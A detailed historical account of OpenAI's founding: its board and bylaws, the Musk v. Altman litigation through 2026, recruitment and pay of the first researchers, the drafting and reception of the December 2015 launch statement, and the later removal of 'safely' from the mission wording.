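The bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016 without Altman's rule about dangerous technology, which would have required staff to ask first before a release. The board could still forbid a release, because it had ultimate authority over everything OpenAI did, but it had to find out about the danger and step in. The confidentiality agreement that came with the offers Brockman described in November may have partly made up for the missing rule.

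The board was smaller than either of Altman's plans. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which reconstructs the membership from archived web pages and tax filings, lists only Musk and Altman, the co-chairs, at the launch. The tax return for 2016 adds Chris Clark, OpenAI's first chief operating officer, and possibly Levy, whose position Loeber could not determine. In its registration form of August 2017, OpenAI named Clark, Musk and Altman as directors and Levy only as an officer. The Peninsula mentions "four founding directors", which probably includes Levy. Most likely, Musk and Altman were the whole board at first and Clark joined them by the end of 2016.

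In August 2017, the board did not include Sutskever or any outsider, such as Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that November that he had "worked hard on gates", who had not even stopped by the office.

The bylaws allowed between one and seven directors. Each had one vote, and a majority had to be present for a decision. With Musk and Altman as the only two directors, neither could act without the other's agreement. With three directors, any two could outvote the third or remove him without giving a reason. OpenAI has acknowledged that Musk's co-founders privately considered removing him in November 2017 but decided against it. If the board was still the same as in August, Altman and Clark could have removed him by themselves.

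This was a weak arrangement for people who wanted to keep any one person from controlling AGI. The directors elected one another every year, and no independent director could challenge the founders, so it was mainly up to the founders to hold themselves to their good intentions. This weakness mattered less at the beginning, when OpenAI had a handful of researchers and nothing dangerous to release.

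OpenAI's founding papers also contradicted each other. Under the certificate, OpenAI "shall not have any members", but the bylaws made every director a member. Members of a nonprofit can have some of the powers that shareholders have in a company, such as electing the board. The contradiction seemed not to matter because the members and directors were the same people. Ten years later, OpenAI's lawyers argued that a California law about appeals for donations did not protect Musk because he had been a member and the law covers appeals to the public, not appeals to a charity's own members.

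### Tax exemption and registration

OpenAI applied for federal tax exemption on 1 September 2016. The Internal Revenue Service granted it on 3 November and backdated it to 8 December 2015, the day of incorporation. It also classified OpenAI as a public charity, so the stricter rules for private foundations did not apply.

YC meanwhile served as OpenAI's "fiscal sponsor", a tax-exempt charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts and uses them to support a project that may not yet have its own exemption. This was close to what Musk had asked for in November, a laboratory independent of YC but supported by it.

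OpenAI was more than eighteen months late in registering with California's attorney general. It received its first assets on 7 January 2016 and had thirty days to register, but the attorney general's office did not receive the form until 28 August 2017.

### Who could enforce the founding promises

The certificate was legally binding, but very few people could sue OpenAI for violating it. The main enforcers were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operated. When OpenAI planned to restructure, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged both officials to intervene, arguing that the plan violated the certificate and therefore exceeded OpenAI's legal powers.

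California's attorney general decided in October 2025 not to object, on certain conditions. The *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) requires the nonprofit to keep its mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation". By then the certificate contained the 2020 wording, so the agreement protected the mission of benefiting humanity but did not restore the promise to seek to open-source technology.

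Musk was no longer a director, so he needed some other right to sue. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, in which the recipient has a legal duty to use property for the charitable purpose it was given for. Musk said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Fortune (2025) described the central question as whether he had made a binding agreement of this kind with Altman and Brockman.

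There was no signed founding agreement to settle the question. According to Courthouse News, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted that there was no contract or gift document with terms and conditions, only a series of emails. Musk later dropped his remaining contract claim.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were general gifts. They reasoned that every donor expects a charity to follow its stated purposes, and that the restrictions Musk's lawyers listed were the same as the commitments in OpenAI's public documents. They said he could enforce a trust of his own only if his gifts had carried their own particular conditions. They also noted that he had given through YC and two donor-advised funds. Such a fund is a charity that takes legal control of a gift, while the donor gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend, but not dictate, where the money goes.

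The bylaws give OpenAI some support here. OpenAI would keep "complete control and discretion over the use of all contributions it receives" unless the board decided otherwise, and Musk was on the board when this rule took effect. But the same part of the bylaws says that a charitable trust can restrict how OpenAI uses particular funds.

### The rulings in Musk v. Altman

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit until the trial. Musk had to show that he was likely to win, but she found that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient by themselves, and there was evidence that Musk had thought of turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She also rejected OpenAI's argument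 that there was "no evidence" that its founders had sought his donations subject to commitments.

Some commentators thought the judge was signalling sympathy for Musk, because she wrote that preventing a breach of trust would be in the public interest. A pseudonymous blogger disagreed in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, pointing out that her remarks applied only if a trust existed. The blogger, who is not a lawyer, seems to be right. The judge had decided only that OpenAI's conversion would be wrong if the founders had made a binding promise.

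On 15 January 2026 the judge sent the case to trial. OpenAI had asked her to rule in its favour without one, which a judge can do only when the parties do not genuinely dispute the facts that matter. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she called the evidence unclear and held that Musk could sue even though he had donated through an intermediary. This removed one of OpenAI's defences but did not settle what anyone had promised.

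Both sides relied heavily on evidence from 2017. In September of that year, Musk said that they needed to work out how to "transition from non-profit" to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In November, Brockman wrote privately that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". These remarks show that both men were open to a for-profit structure by then, but they do not show what the two had agreed in 2015.

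Musk's email of 20 November 2015 is better evidence. Three weeks before the launch, he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, so he did not yet think the laboratory had to be purely a nonprofit. But he donated after the founders had chosen and announced a nonprofit, and he could have relied on that decision even if it had not been his first choice.

The jury did not weigh any of this because it found that Musk had sued too late. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors reached that finding in less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim and sued in August 2024. OpenAI argued that the time had run out because it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019.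 Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until 2023, when a Microsoft investment led OpenAI to remove its cap on investors' profits. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the outcome "substantive" rather than technical. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Molo was right that there was no finding on whether the promises of 2015 were broken.

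Musk's appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quoted his complaint that the decision created "a precedent to loot charities". Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Whether Musk had met the deadline was a question of fact, and *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported her saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Even if Musk won an appeal about the deadline, the appeals court would probably order another trial rather than decide for itself what the founders had promised.

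## Recruiting the first researchers

When Musk accepted Altman's plan in June 2015, they had not hired any researchers. Most of the leading researchers Altman hoped to attract already had good jobs at Google, Facebook or universities, and the new laboratory had no results or name yet.

### The dinner on Sand Hill Road

Brockman was leaving Stripe that year. Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, sent him to Altman for advice, apparently hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that Altman took about three minutes to see that Brockman had made up his mind. Altman asked what he wanted to do next, and they found that they were both thinking about AI. Brockman had run a reading group at Stripe that discussed AI safety, but he had never worked in the field.

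Altman also wanted to recruit Sutskever, whom people kept recommending to him. He says he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference, caught him in a hallway and pitched the idea (Fortune, 2025). They agreed to meet for dinner.

In August, Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and a few others had dinner on Sand Hill Road in Menlo Park. Musk and Altman had agreed on a plan two months earlier, but Haikara, in *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, describes the dinner as the place where the idea of OpenAI first emerged. It may have seemed that way to Sutskever. Brockman's account on his blog fits the emails better. He writes that all the guests came with their own ideas, but that Musk and Altman already had "a crisp vision" of a project to build safe AI for the benefit of humanity.

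Altman and Brockman then started looking for a team. Brockman thought they lacked one essential person, "an AI technical visionary". Sutskever was the obvious candidate, but he took until December to decide.

### Brockman's list and the Napa retreat

Brockman used Yoshua Bengio's advice to make a list of the best researchers to approach, as Cade Metz reported in Wired in April 2016. Many were interested but wanted to know who else was coming.

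Good researchers want good colleagues, so each candidate had a reason to wait until the others had committed. Even if all of them wanted to join, they might all stay where they were. A Summify summary of an interview with Brockman calls this the "symmetry problem". To solve it, he brought the candidates together in the Napa Valley before anyone had a formal offer, so that they could see who else was interested.

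Wojciech Zaremba, who was finishing a doctorate at New York University, overslept and missed the start of his first meeting with Brockman. *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) reports that he met Altman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy in Napa, where they discussed AGI. Metz reported that Brockman offered jobs to ten researchers, all with the same three-week deadline, and nine accepted. The shared deadline probably helped, because nobody could gain much by waiting for the others to decide.

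By November the team also had a technical plan, which Brockman described in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020). It had three steps:

1. Solve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards such as points in a game.
2. Solve unsupervised learning, in which it learns from data that nobody has labelled.
3. Gradually learn more complicated things.

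The plan was short but very ambitious. The first two steps were large open research problems, and the third could cover almost anything. But candidates could see from the plan that they would be working on learning in general rather than on a company's products.

### The first offers

In November 2015 Brockman was offering recruits a salary of $175,000 and, in a separate letter, 0.25% of each YC "batch" during their time at the laboratory. A batch is a group of start-ups that YC funds and advises together. Recruits would receive these shares as advisers to YC. Musk wanted to replace the shares with a cash bonus that employees would earn by staying, and which they could choose to take in YC or SpaceX shares instead.

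The YC shares could have been worth more than the salary. In February 2016 Brockman treated a $125,000 bonus as equal to 0.12% in YC stock. He assumed that staff could not sell the stock for eight years, and he discounted its future value by 20% for each year of waiting. On that assumption, the stock would have to be worth

$125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ $745,000

after eight years to be as good as $125,000 immediately. Brockman rounded this to $750,000 and admitted that the stock was hard to value. At the same rate, the 0.25% in the original offers was worth about $260,000 immediately, or more than $1.5 million after eight years. A recruit who trusted these numbers was not giving up as much as the salary alone suggests.

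Musk and Altman still expected to pay less than their competitors. Both men's 8 December drafts of the launch statement included "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version has "the work is difficult" instead.

### The contest for Sutskever

Sutskever told Haikara that leaving Google Brain was "an extremely difficult decision". He was happy there, the group was doing very well, and staying carried no risk. He testified in May 2026 that he had also turned down an offer of $6 million a year to work for Google's DeepMind, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). He was recalling an offer made more than ten years earlier, but Brockman also described the numbers that Google "threw at Ilya" as a worry in an email of February 2016.

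Musk describes the contest as mainly between himself and Hassabis, with Sutskever going "back and forth" between them. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him calling it "one of the toughest recruiting battles I've ever had". At the trial, Musk added that Google's founders, Page and Sergey Brin, had repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever. Brockman told the jury he had also been in the middle of the effort. According to Local News Matters, he said Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then waver, and that he finally got a yes in a last-minute text message.

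Emails from launch day, 11 December, support Brockman's account of how the recruiting ended. Altman wrote to Musk that morning that he had "just got word" of DeepMind's plan to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day, and that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main annual conference, held that week. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", so he evidently had not secured one himself, and offered to phone anyone who was unsure. Altman replied, "yes committed committed. just gave his word", shortly before the announcement.

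Musk could still have played an important part. Sutskever changed his mind several times, and Musk may well have won him over earlier.

Altman had asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000, to $275,000. In return, it asked everyone to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers and trust the laboratory to take care of them. The promise was unenforceable, but people who had just joined a small, idealistic group might have been embarrassed to break it.

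### What OpenAI and its rivals paid

In February 2016, Brockman asked Musk for advice on pay and listed what other companies were offering. The table compares some of these figures and Sutskever's testimony with the pay reported in OpenAI's public returns, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* reproduces.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | Paid by OpenAI in 2016 | Paid by OpenAI in 2017 |
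|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (Google) | $1,900,000 | $748,908 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, mostly in shares (Google) | $808,243 | not listed |
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million (Facebook) | not listed | $508,584 |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $275,000 | $718,728 |

The figures are not perfectly comparable. Facebook's offer to Zaremba was only verbal, and Schulman thought he could easily get DeepMind up to $300,000. The returns list pay only for directors, officers and some of the best-paid staff.

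Goodfellow, a leading researcher at Google Brain, was the hardest case for Brockman's pay policy. Brockman considered him and Alex Graves, whom he called "a DeepMind loyalist", the two best scientists in the field that OpenAI did not have. He planned to offer Goodfellow the founding team's salary of $275,000, and asked whether he should go higher if Google fought for him. Musk answered, "Let's go higher." Goodfellow did not have an offer until late February, and OpenAI paid him more for about ten months' work than Google had been paying him for a year.

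Sutskever and Goodfellow together received about $2.7 million in 2016, roughly two-fifths of what OpenAI spent on pay that year. Sutskever's pay had fallen sharply to $175,000 by 2018, so his 2016 pay probably included a large signing bonus.

Others had to accept less pay. Andrew Tulloch, an engineer earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was "very close to saying yes" in February 2016 but worried about the size of the pay cut, and he seems to have stayed there. OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month, while Google's package was worth about $11,000. Brockman thought OpenAI might already have lost a candidate over the difference.

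### Why the recruits came

Altman told Musk on launch day that he thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission". This was surprisingly true of some of them. Sutskever earned about $2.8 million from OpenAI in its first three full years. If Google had paid him $6 million a year, he would have earned $18 million over the same period. Zaremba turned down offers from rivals, and told Wired in 2016 that the money was "borderline crazy". Even in 2017, after a large rise, OpenAI paid him less than half of what Facebook had suggested.

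OpenAI had no shares to give Sutskever in 2015, so the shares he held by the time he testified, worth about $7 billion, cannot explain his choice to join.

Schulman and Goodfellow may have cared about the mission just as much as Zaremba did, but their pay is much weaker evidence of it. Schulman's salary at OpenAI was close to what he could have earned at DeepMind, and Goodfellow took no pay cut. Brockman reported that Goodfellow was not mainly concerned with money but wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area.

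Researchers who accepted less money may have had reasons besides the mission. Sutskever became research director of a new laboratory, where he had far more influence than he would have had in a large company. The others could expect to work closely with him and with each other, which is why the Napa retreat mattered. Good colleagues and a sense of purpose could also keep people at DeepMind, as Graves's loyalty suggests.

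Freedom to publish was another attraction, and Sutskever wrote privately in January 2016 that sharing research was useful for recruitment. He told Haikara that he wanted OpenAI's researchers to help others and learn from them, instead of being "insulated within an organization that's inwardly facing". But Google and Facebook already let their researchers publish a lot, so this freedom alone was probably not enough to make anyone leave.

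Musk's fame helped too. Altman still called him "a talent magnet" in 2023, when the two were on bad terms. On launch day, Musk advised the team to look for brilliant people who had not finished their degrees and hire them before they made a breakthrough. This was sensible for a laboratory that could rarely outbid its competitors, since young researchers usually have less to give up. Zaremba and several other founding members were still working on their doctorates or had just finished them.

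### Who counts as a founder

In its launch statement, OpenAI named Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. It listed seven other "founding members", all research engineers or scientists:

- Trevor Blackwell, a robotics engineer who had co-founded YC
- Vicki Cheung, a software engineer
- Andrej Karpathy, who worked on image recognition at Stanford
- Durk Kingma, who had co-invented a popular method of adjusting a network's weights during training
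- John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning from Berkeley
- Pamela Vagata, a software engineer
- Wojciech Zaremba, a deep-learning researcher from New York University

Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The five advisers were Bengio, the robotics researchers Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, the personal-computing pioneer Alan Kay, and Vishal Sikka, the chief executive of the Indian technology company Infosys, which was also a donor. Abbeel soon became an employee, and OpenAI paid him $425,000 in 2016.

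The nine founding members and two co-chairs make eleven founders, the number given in *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company*. Accounts of the lawsuit usually focus on Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, because they argued over control of OpenAI in 2017. Three days after the launch, Fortune (2015) named Reid Hoffman among the people who started OpenAI, although the launch statement mentions him only as a donor.

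No official record can settle the matter. OpenAI had no shares, which a start-up's founders usually divide among themselves at the beginning. Levy, who signed the certificate of incorporation, is not on any of these lists.

Musk claimed the most credit at the trial in 2026. "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people," he said, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). He added that he had taught them everything he knew and provided all the initial funding. But the launch statement names eight other donors, and Altman sent the first known email proposing the laboratory.

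Musk has said since 2023 that he chose "Open" to stand for open source. On 22 November 2015, Brockman told Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were still thinking of new names. Musk suggested "Freemind", as a contrast to DeepMind. Altman briefly proposed "Axon" before deciding that Freemind "definitely conveys the right spirit", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Musk may be right about the name, but this exchange does not show who thought of "OpenAI".

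Altman takes credit for finding Sutskever, and Brockman credits him with proposing a nonprofit. Brockman says that he and Altman put the team together. The emails show Brockman sending offers, gathering information about rivals' pay and negotiating with candidates, so he probably did most of the daily work of recruiting. But he could not have matched Google's pay for Goodfellow without Musk's backing. While the founders were arguing over control, Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk was famous, had "the resources" and had a very good sense of what to work on.

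## Announcing the lab, and how the announcement was received

OpenAI published its launch statement on the afternoon of Friday 11 December 2015, a little over an hour after Altman told Musk that Sutskever had given his word. The statement is about 600 words long and is signed by Brockman, Sutskever and "the OpenAI team".

### Timing and audience

The founders released the statement during NIPS, a machine-learning conference held in Montreal that year. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor and the conference's general chair, wrote in The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015) that they had timed it to coincide. The timing suited a laboratory that needed staff, since many of the people it hoped to hire were in one city and could discuss the news. OpenAI held a small event near the venue the next day, according to *OpenAI* (2015), a blog post from that month.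 Google and Facebook were also recruiting in Montreal, and Lawrence wrote that all three gave parties with open bars to attract young researchers.

Brockman and Musk disagreed at first about the announcement's main audience. In November, Brockman sent Musk an early draft and said that it mostly had to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wanted to aim it more at the general public, with a link to a longer version for recruits, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". By 8 December he had changed his emphasis, telling Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. He added, "Not sure Greg totally gets that," although Brockman had said much the same thing two weeks earlier.

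Brockman and Sutskever published one post for both researchers and general readers. They included a short explanation of deep learning for readers outside the field. They ended the opening paragraphs with an appeal to researchers, saying they hoped the laboratory's goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field".

### From the drafts to the published text

Brockman and Sutskever began by arguing that OpenAI's nonprofit form freed its researchers from financial obligations, so they could "better focus on a positive human impact". They also said the laboratory would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". A laboratory without shareholders does avoid their demands for a return, but it still needs money, and donors and business partners can make demands too. The founders already expected such partners, since they planned to "work with companies to research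 and deploy new technologies".

Their stated goal was to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". They did not define "benefit" or name anyone to judge it. Musk and Altman had each drafted the opening paragraphs on 8 December, Musk first and Altman about an hour later. Musk's draft came slightly closer to a definition. The table compares both drafts with the text of 11 December.

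| Subject | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" | the same | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| Spreading AI | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
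| Concentrated power | "not overly concentrated" | not "in the hands of the few" | no mention |
| Whose wishes count | "all individual human wills" and "the sum of humanity" | "individual human wills" | "individual human wills" |
| Drawback for recruits | low pay | low pay | difficult work |
| Named rivals | none | none | none |

All three texts describe AI as an extension of individual human wills, so people would use it for their own purposes. But people want incompatible things. Only Musk also mentioned what people want collectively, "the future desired by the sum of humanity", and he did not explain how to combine their wishes. Brockman and Sutskever did not explain what should happen when people's wishes conflict.

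The wording about distribution changed the most. Musk's phrase "not overly concentrated" allows some concentration, and Altman's version allows less. The published text replaces the warning about concentrated power with the word "evenly". That is more demanding in one respect, since a technology can be widely available while a few people have much better versions of it. But the published sentence is also weaker, because in both drafts OpenAI would spread AI, while in the final text the founders state their belief in wide distribution without saying who would bring it about.

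Neither man had named a rival in his draft, but a warning about power in the hands of the few could easily have sounded like an accusation against Google. Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted to "shift the dialog towards being about humanity winning" rather than one company. OpenAI also had practical reasons for tact, because it wanted to hire Google's researchers and collaborate with other institutions. Musk was blunter in February 2023, when he tweeted that OpenAI was meant "to serve as a counterweight to Google" (Fortune, 2023).

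The founders played down YC as well. Musk had asked Brockman to make the post less "YC-centric", and in the published version YC Research is just one of nine donors. The line about low pay would have been out of date within a day, because the founding team got a raise.

Brockman and Sutskever's last main claim was about timing. They wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and they treated this uncertainty as a reason to start. When it came within reach, they argued, the world would need "a leading research institution" that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Such an institution takes years to build, so its founders cannot wait for a clear warning. This is a reasonable argument for having one somewhere, but it gives outsiders much less reason to think that OpenAI would become one, or that it would keep putting others first once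 it was in the lead. Brockman and Sutskever wrote only that they were "hoping to grow OpenAI into such an institution".

The announcement ended with the promises about publishing and patents, the list of people involved, and the $1 billion pledged, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

### The missing word "safely"

The sentence about distribution exists in two versions, one with the word "safely" and one without. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the whole statement for the Future of Life Institute on 11 December, including the words "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quoted the same words moments after the statement appeared. MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) quoted them that day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar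 Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted them the day after. Future Timeline (2015) still included "safely" in a quotation dated 16 December.

In a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's page, the sentence ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The page still has its original date and no correction note.

The word "safely" was therefore there at publication and had gone by June 2026, but these copies do not show more precisely when it was removed. Two early quotations omit it, but both are loose and may simply have shortened the phrase, so they are weak evidence that the word disappeared within a week. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated 11 December, joined two passages in the opposite order from the original. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), dated 17 December, changed "advance" to "advancing".

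The word "safely" allowed the founders to withhold a dangerous system without going back on what they had said. The 2026 version omits it and limits distribution only by what is possible. Anyone who mistakes that version for the original will think the founders were more committed to spreading AI, and less concerned about its dangers, than they said they were in 2015.

In June 2016, OpenAI stated that its mission was "to build safe AI" and to distribute AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible (OpenAI, 2016). This resembles the earlier sentence but makes a different promise, because a laboratory can share benefits, such as money or useful services, while keeping the AI itself private.

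OpenAI also removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the word was missing from the 2024 return, which became public in November 2025.

### What Musk and Altman told Steven Levy

Musk and Altman went further in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy than Brockman and Sutskever did in writing. Levy published the interview on Medium on launch day under the headline "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers from Taking Over", so the attempt to keep YC in the background failed within hours.

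Slate Star Codex quotes much of the conversation. Musk said that one school of thought favoured a small number of AIs and another favoured many, and added, "We think probably many is good." Altman talked about "individual empowerment", a phrase from his June plan, and contrasted it with a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. He also named Google, the rival that he and the others had kept out of the statement, saying that OpenAI did not have to try to enrich shareholders because it was not a for-profit company "like a Google".

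Levy asked whether OpenAI's technology could surpass human intelligence. Altman expected it to, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone, instead of "just Google". He said, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone", but added that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share their own versions. He was describing the more permissive kind of open-source licence, which lets a company build a private product on public code.

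This was a much bigger promise than the one in the statement, where Brockman and Sutskever had said only that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish. It also conflicted with Altman's own proposal of 20 November that staff should need the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity. He may have thought such cases were too remote to mention, but he made no exception for them in his answer, so anyone who read the interview had good reason to expect OpenAI to give everything away.

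Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering "Dr. Evil" if he used its technology. Musk called this an excellent question, which they had "debated quite a bit". Altman said that just as most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. If there were just one AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, he said, nothing could counteract it when it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Musk similarly said, as quoted by The Kurzweil Library, that the best defence was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Both men assumed that the good actors' systems would be roughly as strong as Dr. Evil's, and that people would be able to control the systems they had.

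### The press

Musk had predicted that the press would mostly quote the announcement's opening paragraphs. Many reporters did, but several quoted a darker passage further down, in which Brockman and Sutskever wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good and also "damage society if built or used incorrectly". The news agency AFP used it in *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), and so did The Next Web, Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) and Future Timeline.

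The general press focused mainly on the money. AFP put the $1 billion in its headline and first sentence, but wrote that backers had "pledged" it. Others treated it as money OpenAI already had. On launch day, Higginbotham wrote in Fortune of "the $1 billion donated", and The Next Web described OpenAI as having "nearly $1 billion in funding". Popular Science was more careful, writing that the founders "claim to have garnered" a billion dollars, most of which never arrived.

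OpenAI's $1 billion pledge was not unique. The Kurzweil Library mentioned that Toyota had recently announced the same amount for AI and robotics research with Stanford and MIT. Toyota had said it would spend the money over five years, whereas OpenAI's backers had not given a deadline.

Higginbotham cared more about OpenAI being a nonprofit. She wrote that most AI research took place in companies or in universities with close ties to them, and that commercial interests ultimately guided the work even when researchers published it. After years of covering the field, she thought it was "great to see an organization like this exist". She also wrote that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Altman had told Levy the same thing, but the launch statement did not promise it.

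Higginbotham objected that everyone involved came from the technology industry. She had reason to worry, since Musk and Altman were probably the only directors at first. She wanted to see people from Washington, and activists who believed that biased software had already harmed their communities. In an update to the article, she pointed to the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which two academics, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Noel Sharkey, launched in London on the same day. The foundation was inviting lawyers, activists and philosophers as well as engineers, and Higginbotham suggested that the two organisations talk to each other.

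On 15 December, the philosopher Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, raised a related problem when he asked MIT Technology Review (2015), "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" He noted that some of OpenAI's backers were known for libertarian views that the public might not share, and he thought Tesla had acted questionably by testing unfinished self-driving technology on public roads. He added that things could still go wrong without a financial incentive.

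Lin's question was probably the best anyone asked that week. Less than two years later, the founders were fighting over who would control OpenAI, although they all still said they wanted AI to benefit humanity. The launch statement did not help, because it had not specified who would decide what benefiting humanity meant.

Some journalists linked the launch to a wider argument about whether AI was dangerous. On 14 December, a columnist for Fortune compared it with a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, the head of the AI institute set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Bostrom had warned at the TED conference in March that people might fail to keep a superintelligent "genie" in its bottle. Etzioni had replied that AI would not exterminate people but would "empower us to tackle real problems". OpenAI's founders shared some of Bostrom's fears, but their proposed response sounded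 closer to Etzioni's view.

Programmers were very interested. On Hacker News, a discussion site, the statement received 1,107 points and 376 comments on launch day, according to *HN Time Capsule* (2025), a page on Karpathy's website. Levy's interview came second with 344 points. A high score is a sign of interest rather than agreement, and many readers already had some connection to Altman's start-up world because YC runs Hacker News.

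### Researchers and the argument about data

The reporter for MIT Technology Review spent the week of the launch at the NIPS conference and found that many researchers were beginning to think about the long-term effects of AI. One symposium covered ethical questions, from unemployment to the survival of the human race. But most of the talks were about new mathematical methods, and the reporter didn't think these would make anyone fear for humanity's future. The reporter mildly welcomed OpenAI, but thought deep learning would need a lot of help to reach even "toddler-like levels of intelligence". Deep learning did need much more work, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than seven years later.

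Lawrence gave the most detailed response from a machine-learning researcher. In his Guardian article of 14 December, he praised OpenAI's plan to publish code and papers as "admirable" and its first recruits as "of the highest quality". But he pointed out that Google and Facebook already published code and papers, and doubted that open algorithms would help other people as much as the founders hoped.

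He compared machine learning to baking, with the algorithm as the recipe, the data as the ingredients and the computers as the kitchen. A programmer who publishes a learning algorithm gives away only the recipe. Someone who wants the cake, a program that makes good decisions, also needs a lot of good data and enough computing power to learn from it. He thought academics had invented the important algorithms years earlier, and that a shortage of data and computers had held the field back.

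Lawrence thought this also explained why Google and Facebook shared their methods so generously, since their real value was in the data they held about their users. His explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the companies also had to let the academics they hired continue publishing. He added that most companies made money by predicting customers' interests with fairly simple methods and a vast amount of data, so an ordinary business would gain little from free deep-learning code.

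Lawrence concluded that OpenAI would have to find data for its own research, perhaps through partnerships. He also concluded that if OpenAI wanted everyone to benefit from AI, people would need a shared supply of good data. He compared this supply to a local farmers' market and thought it might be harder to build than a system for sharing algorithms. He had an interest in the second conclusion because he had founded the Open Data Science Initiative the year before.

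He was less right about OpenAI's need for data than about everyone else's. The team planned to start with reinforcement learning, in which a program that plays a game produces new examples with every attempt, so nobody has to collect them in advance. For language, Alec Radford and his colleagues trained GPT-1, an early ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, on 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure stories, according to Longreads (2023). They then refined it on material that included questions and answers from Quora. They did not need the private records that Google and Facebook kept about their users.

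Lawrence's point about computing has held up better. Computing turned out to be extremely expensive, and the expense did much to undermine the nonprofit form, which he had not questioned. OpenAI has since written that a nonprofit seemed right at the time, but that its structure "would have to evolve to attract the capital necessary for the mission". Musk's doubts about the structure before the launch had been about incentives, not the cost of research.

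### Rival laboratories

The clearest response from a rival came from DeepMind, which prepared counteroffers during the conference. Altman told Musk shortly before the announcement that the team felt great and was saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Most of the offers had not yet arrived, and Musk was his main backer, so Altman had reason to make the mood sound good.

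OpenAI's openness posed little challenge to the other companies. Google had just released TensorFlow, and Facebook had announced that it would publish the design of Big Sur, its server for training neural networks, as The Kurzweil Library reported. They could match nearly everything OpenAI had promised in writing, except sharing all their patents and operating without shareholders.

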